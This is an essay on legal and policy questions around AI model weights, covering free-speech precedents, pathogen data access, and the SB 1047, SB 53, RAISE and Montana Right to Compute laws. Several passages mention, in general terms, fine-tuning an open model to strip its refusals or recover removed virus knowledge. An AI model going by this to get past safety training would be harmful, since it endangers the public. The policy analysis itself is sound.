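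In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted an injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* that blocked a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He conceded that nobody could use the article to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one faster, at a time when only five countries had the weapon.

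The judge's main argument rested on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly silencing the magazine would damage a cherished right, but people can repeal bad laws and overthrow dictators. Nobody can reverse a nuclear war, which might result from wrongly allowing publication. Safety-first advocates now make much the same argument about releasing model weights. This reasoning takes little account of probability, so if the feared harm is terrible enough, a judge who follows it will always find for the government, however unlikely the harm is.

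Warren also distinguished the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had let newspapers print a classified history of the Vietnam War. Those documents were about the past, he wrote, and no law clearly forbade printing them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act did forbid disclosing bomb designs.

The injunction failed anyway. By the summer the magazine was back before the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, arguing that others had already published the same concepts. A newspaper then printed a letter setting out the design, the government gave up, and Morland's article appeared in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. No higher court ever reviewed Warren's decision. Morland had worked from public sources and interviews, so others could repeat his work. Training a frontier model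 is much harder to repeat, so an injunction against publishing weights might hold for longer.

### The program that unlocked DVDs

The Second Circuit's 2001 decision in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* is probably a better guide to how a court would treat model weights. Eric Corley, who published a hackers' magazine, had posted DeCSS, a program that removes the copy protection from DVDs. Film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans distributing such tools.

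The judges agreed with Corley that code can be speech, but they still upheld an order to take the program down because the order targeted what DeCSS did, not what it expressed. They compared the order to a ban on skeleton keys that happen to have a slogan engraved on them. Unlike a blueprint, which someone must read, understand and build from, a program can act at the click of a mouse and spread around the world at once. The government can justify a rule of this kind by showing that it serves a substantial interest and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary, which is far easier than showing immediate and irreparable harm to the nation.

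The same law could apply to researchers. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* mentions Edward Felten, a professor who broke the protection on digital music and was threatened with legal liability if he presented his findings.

### Applying the cases to AI

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) worked out what these precedents would mean for each part of AI in turn. They were looking for restrictions that would survive in court. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt dangerous AI development.

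The First Amendment probably protects the code that trains and runs a model, although it might protect a company's code less than a professor's. Engineers write, read and argue about this code, and universities teach it. In these respects it closely resembles the encryption program Snuffle.

Mark and Scher think model weights are probably unprotected. Weights are closer to object code, because their purpose is to instruct a machine and nobody discusses a model's trillion numbers one by one. A file of weights also contains nearly everything that makes a model work, whereas Bernstein's programs filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything because he had left out a necessary component.

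**Research papers.** If the government declared certain AI research secret, as the Atomic Energy Act does for bomb designs, that would not by itself stop a journal from printing it. Officials would have to ask a court for a ban, which Mark and Scher call a "classic" prior restraint and which judges presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to prove that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark and Scher concede that in 2025 it had no evidence about AI comparable to the actual hydrogen bombs it could point to in 1979.

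The First Amendment also does not stop scientists from voluntarily keeping their work secret. In 1940 physicists led by Leo Szilard held back several papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One showed that graphite works well in a reactor. German scientists had measured this wrongly, so they turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. AI companies also keep their methods secret, mostly for commercial reasons, and readers have no constitutional right to make them publish.

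If the government required a licence to publish a model's weights or sell access to it, Mark and Scher would call this an "administrative" prior restraint. They think the requirement could survive a legal challenge if the agency had clear standards, decided promptly, allowed appeals to a court and carried the burden of justifying a refusal. The export rules of the 1990s failed nearly all of these tests. Congress would also have to pass a new law authorising the agency to require licences, because the Supreme Court now expects explicit authority for rules of such economic importance.

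How strictly a court examined the licence would depend on the licence's purpose. If the rule were neutral about content, like the one in *Corley*, an important public interest would be enough. But a test of whether a model gives instructions for biological weapons depends on what the model writes, so a court might treat it as regulating content and demand a compelling interest and a narrow rule. Mark and Scher think the government could still win, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train terrorist groups even in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because the law in *Holder* applied only to people who worked with named groups, not to independent advocates, and someone who posts weights publicly is not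 working with any particular group.

### A civil-libertarian reading

Someone more worried about censorship could read the same cases differently. The Ninth Circuit left open whether object code is protected, because Snuffle involved none and nobody had shown the judges how cryptographers might use it to express ideas. Mark and Scher write as though the court had refused to protect it. A lawyer defending open weights could point out that researchers publish them so that others can check their results and study how a model works. The judges valued source code partly because other scientists could compile and test it, and outsiders cannot thoroughly test a model they cannot run.

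Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment probably protects text that a person writes with a model's help, as that person's own speech. If so, licensing models resembles licensing printing presses. A press is not speech either, but lawyers came to distrust prior restraint mainly because England had licensed its printers.

Vague licensing powers can also deter criticism. The Ninth Circuit had evidence that software companies avoided criticising the export rules because they depended on the officials who ran them. An AI company waiting for approval of its next model would have the same incentive to keep quiet. The judges also held that a licensing scheme which gives officials unchecked discretion is suspect whether or not it targets particular ideas, so the government could not defend a vague AI licence by calling it neutral.

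American export law already partly accommodates this view. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that current rules exempt software that is already widely distributed, and it traces the exemption to First Amendment values.

These arguments probably give weights some constitutional protection, but it may not be enough to prevent restrictions. The judges in *Corley* accepted that DeCSS was partly speech and still banned it. Mark and Scher list later cases in which courts upheld restrictions on nuclear simulation software and on files for 3D-printed guns. In most of them, the judges did not deny that code can be speech but thought the government had a good enough reason for the restrictions.

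### Pathogen data

In the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists warned Judge Warren that the same problem would arise with other technologies. It named recombinant DNA, which might one day produce both means of destruction that nobody should publish and policy questions the public would badly need to discuss. The warning now applies in practice to biological AI models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text. Scientists use them to predict the effects of mutations or to propose new sequences.

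Some developers choose to exclude pathogen data from training. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released a genome model called Evo 2. It published the weights, code and training data, which makes Evo 2 one of the most open models of its size, but it first removed the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data. This does not restrict anyone's speech, because developers are free to choose what they train on.

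Anyone who has both the weights and the missing data can weaken this protection by training the model further. Researchers who tried this in 2025 recovered part of the ability that Arc had tried to keep out of its model. Leaving data out therefore works best if the data is also hard to get, which is the idea behind tiered access. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, proposed sorting pathogen data into five levels, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Almost all biological data would stay open. Scientists would have to prove their identity and explain why they needed the more sensitive data, and they could use the most sensitive data only on secure computers.

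Whether courts would uphold such a scheme would depend on who imposes it. The operator of a public database can probably set conditions on access to its records, and an agency can set some conditions on the research it funds. A congressional ban on a private laboratory publishing its own results would be the classic prior restraint that Mark and Scher describe.

Libertarians' first objection concerns who would decide what to restrict. In a case much like Bernstein's, the Dutch government in 2012 made the virologist Ron Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could publish a paper on bird flu. He applied under protest and got it. In the same dispute, an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details, but a few months later it supported publication. There have been problems with private gatekeepers too. GISAID, a database through which laboratories share virus sequences,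 requires users to register and accept its terms. In March 2023 it temporarily locked out several scientists who had analysed data from the Wuhan market at the centre of the debate over Covid's origin.

The other objection is that restrictions could hold back research. A model that knows little about human viruses is of little use to someone designing a vaccine or tracking an outbreak. Well-known universities would pass the vetting easily, while an independent researcher or a small laboratory in a poor country might not. If Buterin is right that people should speed up defensive technologies, restricting the data that defenders use could be a serious mistake.

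Supporters reply that they would withhold only a narrow set of data, which qualified scientists could still use. Evo 2 remains useful for most of biology, which suggests that this is possible. I find the reply fairly persuasive as long as the set stays narrow.

Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would help keep it so, and these are roughly the safeguards the encryption rules lacked. Tiered access is also much more effective for unpublished data than for the many viral genomes already in public databases, which are as hard to recall as released model weights.

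### How far the encryption comparison goes

Several lessons of the 1990s largely apply to AI. Putting software online makes it available abroad, so a rule against exporting software also restricts publishing it online. Vague official powers frighten people who have done nothing wrong. Controls can also weaken the security they are meant to protect. The Ninth Circuit observed that ordinary people needed encryption to protect their bank details and private conversations from criminals as well as from the government. A dissident who runs an AI model on their own laptop gains similar privacy.

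But encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. A criminal can use it to hide a plot but must still carry the plot out by other means, and the main harm to everyone else is that the police find it harder to intercept messages. An AI model that finds flaws in a hospital's software, or helps someone make a pathogen, contributes to the attack itself, and the victims never chose to use the model. For capabilities like these, the cases on DVD-unlocking programs and gun files are closer precedents than *Bernstein*.

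The same model that lets a dissident draft a leaflet in private may also help someone break into a computer network, and its developer cannot publish the weights for one use without the other. The developer can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous ability during training, as Arc did, or test the finished model and decide whether it is safe enough to release. Developers of encryption never had the first option, because a cipher that protects a bank protects a smuggler equally well.

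## California's SB 1047 and responsibility for open models

A developer can test a model carefully before publishing its weights and still misjudge how people will use it. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that could have made the developer pay for the resulting damage, even if someone else had modified the model first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, got a much milder law passed, and New York then copied most of that law.

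### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to "covered models". A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

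Before training a covered model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangers, including those that appear only after someone modifies the model, and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before release, it had to run the tests, record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" remained.

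The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered damage on that scale by a model acting with little supervision, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime, as well as other harms of similar gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is roughly the idea of marginal risk.

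The state attorney general would have enforced the bill by suing developers. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute, and 30% for a later violation. The attorney general could also have sought damages. Employees whose developer punished them for reporting a danger could have asked a court for an injunction. Companies that ran large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing to train a covered model, much as Dean Ball had proposed for cloud companies.

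### When a stranger modifies the model

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $150 million, and publishes the weights. A stranger spends $50,000 on fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals, then uses it to attack a power grid and does $600 million of damage. The attack is a crime with or without SB 1047, but the stranger almost certainly cannot pay for the damage.

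The version that Wiener introduced in February 2024, in the California Legislature's first printing, gave the company two ways to publish:

1. It could certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of the model having a hazardous capability or coming close to one. It had to allow for what experts could get out of the model by fine-tuning it.
2. If it could not certify this, it had to adopt reasonable safeguards to prevent anyone from causing critical harm with the model or a modified copy. It had to withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

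Under SB 1047, a company that certified its model as safe would have had no protection if the certificate was unreasonable because it overlooked a foreseeable danger. A company that relied on safeguards instead would have struggled to name one that could have worked, since anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A court could then have fined the company and ordered it to pay damages and delete the weights. However much work someone else had put into modifying the model, the result counted as a "derivative model", and nearly all the duties fell on the original developer.

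The shutdown rule was even harder to follow. The February text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer in the possession of "a person", without specifying which person. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance, a coalition founded by IBM and Meta, asked how a developer could switch off a model that other people had already downloaded. It suspected that the bill was meant to freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level.

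Advocates of open models therefore said that nobody could safely publish a powerful one. The developer of a closed model can keep meeting a duty of this kind after release, but a developer that publishes weights has to get everything right beforehand and then bear the risk for as long as copies exist. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software companies, objected in May that developers might be liable for uses they could not control.

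Wiener amended the bill several times, most heavily in August. The final text required a developer to shut down only the copies it controlled. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, explains the other main changes. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in American negligence law, instead of providing the "reasonable assurance" required by earlier drafts. They would be liable only if their model had caused or materially enabled the harm. Anyone who fine-tuned a model for less than $10 million would not count as a developer.

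In the example, the attorney general would now have to show that the company had been careless and that its model had really helped the attacker. If, before release, the company had removed the refusals itself and found the model little use for attacking a grid, it would have a strong defence. If it had found that the model could plan the attack and published it anyway, it could face a fine of up to $15 million as well as damages. If the stranger had instead spent $25 million and used more than 3 × 10^25 operations, they would have become the developer of a new covered model. According to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024), Wiener said the original company would not be responsible for what was effectively a different model.

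Even after the amendments, the company remained responsible for some copies outside its control, because its duty to take reasonable care extended to derivatives in anyone's hands. Some people read the amendments as ending that responsibility. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described the liability as covering models that developers "directly control", which was true of the shutdown rule but not of the duty of care.

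The final text also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost *more* than $10 million, so the stranger's $50,000 copy would have fit neither definition. The company's lawyers would surely have used this in its defense, and the attorney general could have answered that publishing the original model had materially enabled the attack.

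By August, a developer could have published a covered model safely if tests showed that it was not very dangerous even with its refusals removed. The bill's sponsors said much the same in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*. Developers still had some reason to worry, because no court had decided what reasonable care means for published weights. A court could consider whether a developer's safety protocol was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. Most of those companies kept their models closed and could monitor users, so a developer that published weights might have looked careless by comparison.

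### Who opposed it and who supported it

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued in August 2024 that no developer could predict every misuse of a model. She also thought programmers would hesitate to build on models that might be shut down. Andreessen Horowitz, which strongly opposed the bill, had invested in her start-up. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought that regulating research and development would be disastrous for the industry and that the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent were an illusion.

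Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, made the opponents' best argument. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law held motor makers liable for the bombs, they would stop making motors or make them too weak to be useful. He wanted governments to regulate the blender and the bomb instead of the motor.

Ng's motor analogy works well for most models, which do many harmless things and contribute little to any one crime. It works less well for a model that can plan and carry out an attack, because such a model would contribute much more to the attack than a motor contributes to a bomb. The bill's reasonable-care standard was also less unusual than Ng's example implies, since American law already holds manufacturers liable for some foreseeable misuse of their products. If the attacker cannot pay, someone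 else has to bear the loss, and the developer, unlike the victims, can at least test the model before releasing it.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks, supported the bill. In August they signed a letter calling it the bare minimum for effective regulation. Elon Musk said the decision was tough but California should probably pass the bill, although his company, xAI, was training models large enough to fall under it. Anthropic wrote after the August amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill and said such rules should come from the federal government.

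### Whether it would have hit start-ups

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) claimed that the bill would burden start-ups. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, it called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because even early-stage AI companies routinely spent more than that on training. As evidence, it cited the many start-ups that had raised well over $100 million from investors. But a start-up cannot spend everything it raises on a single training run, because it also has to pay its staff, run experiments and serve its customers.

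According to the letter, at least three existing models had used more than 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. To be covered, a model trained from scratch had to use more than three times as much computing. None of the three models came from a small company.

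The firm had a stronger argument that thresholds go out of date, though it applies only to limits set solely in operations. The firm cited an estimate that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, developers who used 3 × 10^25 operations would pass 10^26 in about ten months. It also pointed to the export controls of the 1990s, whose limits on supercomputers would now cover a smartphone. But the bill also had a dollar threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a model trained with 10^26 operations will eventually cost less than $100 million to train and no longer be covered. The criticism would have been fair of the February version, which had no dollar threshold.

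The firm also complained that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model, including start-ups that build on open models. Amendments two weeks later dealt with this by adding the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. They also removed a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the penalty of perjury, which the firm had attacked at length.

Start-ups could still have suffered indirectly. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported opponents' fear that companies like Meta would close their models to reduce their liability, leaving start-ups with nothing to build on. An exemption for small companies would not have protected them from this. The worry was more reasonable than the claim that the bill covered start-ups directly, although nobody could say how likely Meta was to close its models. Mozilla, EleutherAI and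 Hugging Face (2024), which develop or host open AI, supported the bill's aims but asked Wiener for further changes to protect the open-source community.

### Newsom's veto

The industry lobbied hard against the bill, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). The Assembly still passed it by 49 votes to 15, as Senator Scott Wiener's office reported in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

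His reasons differed from those of the start-ups and open-source groups. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models could turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used for critical decisions or in a risky setting. He did not mention open-source models. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

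Events soon supported part of this. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model, which was close to the best American models of the time. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million, about a seventeenth of the bill's threshold. This suggests that cost is a poor guide to what a model can do, though it doesn't mean that V3 was dangerous. Lowering the threshold to cover such models would have brought in the start-ups that opponents wanted to protect. Newsom's other suggestion, to regulate risky uses, is much like Ng's and does little to stop people who ignore the rules.

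### What SB 53 asks of someone who releases weights

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on regulation, and Li was one of its three leaders, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. The group reported in June 2025, and Newsom signed Wiener's new bill, SB 53, that September. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* notes that Wiener calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law.

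The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Publishing weights therefore counts as deployment. What the publisher must do depends mainly on its size:

- **Up to 10^26 operations.** The publisher owes nothing. Because the law looks at the computing that a developer used itself, this seems to include almost everyone who fine-tunes somebody else's model.
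- **More than 10^26 operations, but revenue of $500 million or less.** The developer must publish a short report by the time of release, giving a way to contact it, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. The law sets no fine for a developer of this size that breaks these rules.
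- **More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million.** The developer must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

The law does not require developers to be able to shut down their models, nor does it forbid them to release risky ones. It requires large developers to explain how they secure "unreleased" weights, which implies that they may release others. The revenue threshold also helps companies that have raised a lot of money but do not yet sell much, the kind Andreessen Horowitz had in mind.

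Under SB 53, the company in the earlier example would probably owe nothing after the attack on the power grid. The law counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion, and counts a cyberattack only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. A person directed this attack, and it did $600 million of damage, so the company would apparently not have to report it. If the stranger had used the model's expert help to make a biological weapon that killed more than 50 people, the company would have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. It could be fined for failing to report or for violating its own framework, but SB 53 sets no penalty for the deaths. Victims could still sue under ordinary negligence law.

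The framework is the weakest part of SB 53 because the developer writes it. A company can be fined for skipping a strict test it promised to run, but it can avoid that risk by promising very little.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first passed a bill closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) forbade large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. When someone else misused a model, the developer would be responsible for the harm only if its own actions were a substantial factor, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those actions, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented it.

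This was a sensible compromise, because it would have protected a developer if someone misused its model in an unlikely way, but not if the developer had ignored an obvious danger. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 removed both the ban on risky releases and the rule about strangers.

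The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), takes most of its definitions from SB 53 and comes into force on 1 January 2027. It allows 72 hours to report an incident and exempts universities in the state that are doing academic research. Large developers must also file an ownership statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs before they develop or release a frontier model in New York. The text gives officials no power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous, though libertarians might see these requirements as the beginning of licensing. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the regulator can write further rules.

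| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, first version | RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations |
| Heaviest duties apply to | All developers of covered models | Revenue above $500 million | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Revenue above $500 million |
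| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Must be able to shut the model down | Yes, for copies it controls | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine, first violation | 10% of training compute cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

Some legislators want to strengthen the disclosure laws. New York's *Senate Bill 10456*, introduced in May 2026, would set minimum standards for the frameworks. A later section discusses a newer California proposal and several federal bills on frontier AI.

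### Whether open models have suffered

Nobody can test the predictions about SB 1047, because it never became law. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and no developer seems to have said publicly that it withheld weights because of that law. Companies have continued to release capable open-weight models, including Kimi K3 in July. These releases are weak evidence about California's influence, since most of the leading open-weight models come from China, where a state attorney general would find it hard to collect a fine.

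Meta is a better test, because opponents of SB 1047 had named it as the company most likely to stop releasing open models. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, for safety reasons. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 ten months earlier and had not yet signed SB 53. A large company can evidently become more cautious about open release without a liability law, so even if SB 1047 had become law, it would have been hard to tell how much of any retreat it had caused.

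## Montana's Right to Compute Act

In 2025, Montana passed a law to restrain its own officials, while California and New York were writing duties for AI developers. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, introduced the bill in January, and the governor signed it on 16 April, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Montana was the first state to pass such a law, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), and no other state appears to have passed one since.

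### The legal test

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) declares that two rights in the state constitution, the right to acquire and protect property and the freedom of expression, also "embody the notion" of a fundamental right to own and use technological tools. Government restrictions on the private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources" must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Computational resources include almost anything that processes information, from a sensor or an algorithm to a data centre. The rule covers state, county and town restrictions, including laws, ordinances, permits, tests and administrative practices.

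American lawyers call this test strict scrutiny, and courts normally reserve it for matters such as censorship and racial discrimination. A company that challenges an ordinary business regulation must show that the rule has no rational basis, and it nearly always loses. Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that it needs the rule. A right-to-compute law therefore "flips the burden of proof from the citizen to the government", as Morabito put it in *Jake Morabito Testimony in New Hampshire*.

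Supporters don't always describe the test accurately. Morabito also said that officials would have to justify new rules before they took effect, but Montana's law doesn't require such a review, so a rule stands until somebody sues. Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) says the government must prove a "legitimate interest", which is far easier to prove than a compelling one.

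The Act defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order in protecting the public, which the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. It gives four examples:

- making sure that critical infrastructure under AI control has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
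- preventing or stopping common-law nuisances that the physical infrastructure of a data centre creates

Judges may accept other interests too. They will also have to interpret an awkward clause in the central rule, which refers to restrictions on computing "which infringes on" the rights to property and expression. The clause could describe all such restrictions, or it could set a condition. If it sets a condition, a challenger would have to prove an infringement before the government had to justify anything, and much of the advantage would disappear.

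### From shutdown to paperwork

The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as Zolnikov introduced it, required anyone who let an AI system control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the system's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. They also needed a fallback plan, which they had to test and to review every year.

The enacted law requires only that the operator write a risk management policy after deploying the system. The policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised framework, such as that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Act sets no deadline, requires no tests and provides no penalty. The requirement applies only to AI that makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", a phrase the Act does not define.

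Legislators also slightly loosened the bill's limits on officials. The original bill recognised only compelling interests in public health or safety, and its list of restrictions included fees. The final text removed that limit and the reference to fees, so a town can now cite other interests and has a better argument for charging a data centre a fee.

Losing the shutdown rule seems a mistake even by libertarian standards, because it would have applied to a dangerous use of AI and left ownership of computers alone. *Right to Compute Explained*, in which Barkley and Chinault argue for these laws on behalf of the Abundance Institute, lists human override mechanisms among the safeguards that a good right-to-compute law can keep.

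### A permit to train large models

Suppose a Montana agency required a permit to train any model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. Barkley and Chinault regard licensing by computing threshold as an infringement of the right. A court would probably reason as follows:

1. The Act applies, because it names permits and because training a model is a lawful use of computers.
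2. The agency has a compelling interest. Stopping a model from helping someone make a pathogen is not among the four examples, but few judges would doubt the importance of preventing mass deaths.
3. The agency must demonstrate that the permit is necessary. It could present tests of existing models of that size, but the developer would answer that anyone could avoid the permit by training in Wyoming.
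4. The permit must be narrowly tailored. A threshold in operations would catch a large weather model and miss a small model that had learned from virus genomes. The agency could also get much of the same protection from a milder rule, such as a safety test before release.

The permit would probably fail at the third or fourth step. A rule requiring developers to test, before release, whether a model helps with weapons would have a better chance because it targets the danger directly.

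Safety-first advocates have reason to worry about the word "demonstrably". Morabito praises the approach for making agencies concentrate on "tangible, proven threats". The statute does not require the state to wait until someone is hurt, since careful test results could demonstrate a danger beforehand. If it did, the state could act against a model that helps people start pandemics only after a pandemic, when nobody could recall the weights. Requiring some evidence also guards against the weakness of the hydrogen bomb ruling, which took little account of how likely the harm was.

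In practice the Act mainly restrains state agencies and local governments, because the legislature could avoid the test by enacting the permit itself. One legislature cannot bind the next by ordinary statute, so the newer law would normally prevail over the Act. A developer would then have to persuade a court that the Montana constitution protects computing, and judges don't have to accept the legislature's view of what the constitution means.

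### A town that refuses a data centre

The first real dispute is in Missoula, in western Montana. In October 2026 its council adopted an ordinance to stop data centres expanding within the city limits. *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the council widened the definition of a data centre to close what city staff called a "loophole".

CubCloud AI, a local company that wants to expand, sued on 4 November with help from the Goldwater Institute, a free-market group in Arizona. CubCloud's lawyer, Dave Roland, argues that a blanket rule that covers the company cannot be narrowly tailored to noise, light or pollution (quoted in Fairbanks 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). No court appears to have ruled on this claim or applied the Act in any other case.

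The city's easiest argument would be nuisance. At common law, a nuisance is an unreasonable interference with other people's use of their land, such as a constant roar from generators. Higher electricity bills fit that definition less well, and a dislike of AI companies does not fit it. Even if the complaint were noise, the city would have to explain why a decibel limit was not enough. A total ban would treat a room of quiet servers the same as a campus with its own power plant, so I expect it would fail if the court applied the test in full.

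The city could instead deny that the test applies. For a century, American courts have let towns separate industry from homes, so a judge might find that ordinary zoning does not infringe property rights. Another state law, Montana Code Annotated's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025), forbids local governments to keep cryptocurrency miners out of industrial zones. The city could argue that this law shows legislators override zoning explicitly when they intend to. CubCloud could reply that the Act's definitions name ordinances and permits, and that supporters expected it to affect zoning. Mountain States Policy Center's *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act*, for example, promised protection from excessive local ordinances.

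The surrounding county has been more careful. Missoula County paused construction for a year in July, after a company proposed a data centre of up to 29 megawatts at an old mill. *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation* (Drew, 2026) reports that officials cited potential effects on noise, air, water and energy. In November the commissioners accepted an impact study and told staff to draft new zoning rules, according to *Missoula County moves forward with data center regulations* (Fairbanks, 2026). A temporary pause is easier to defend than a permanent ban, and the study gives the county evidence for any rules that follow.

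Elsewhere the Act has left officials unsure of their powers. In Yellowstone County, where a developer wants to build on 5,000 acres near the town of Broadview, more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require two-thirds of voters to approve any data centre. "We don't know what we have the power to do," the county commission's chair told Vanderby (2026), in *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*. A public vote fits the Act badly because voters need not give a reason, let alone show that a restriction is necessary. Separately, the county's lawyers thought the petition was probably unlawful because the Montana Supreme Court had already struck down a citizens' initiative on wind farms.

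### Property rights and local majorities

Many Americans want the power over data centres that Montana's towns may have lost. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states on 3 November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centres in every case except Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected a review requirement. None of the measures was in Montana.

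*Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums among the measures that passed. Nine of the 41 measures were not binding. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters worried mainly about water, electricity, noise and land. The results are therefore poor evidence that the public supports safety-first governance of AI models.

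Strict believers in property rights hold that an owner who harms nobody doesn't need the neighbours' permission, however many of them object, just as a newspaper doesn't need permission from its readers. The neighbours can answer that a data centre does harm them, through noise they can't escape and power lines they may have to help pay for. Requiring a town to name the harm and try milder remedies first is a fair way to settle disputes about noise. It works less well when residents object to the scale of a project, because a noise limit doesn't make the project smaller.

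People who fear centralised control could support either side. The Act protects a company from a town council, but it does so by letting state judges overrule the council. Some might prefer to let a small town turn away a very large company, especially since the refusal stops nobody in the town from using AI. But if enough towns refused, computing would become scarcer everywhere, and start-ups that already struggle to get chips would probably suffer before Anthropic or OpenAI did.

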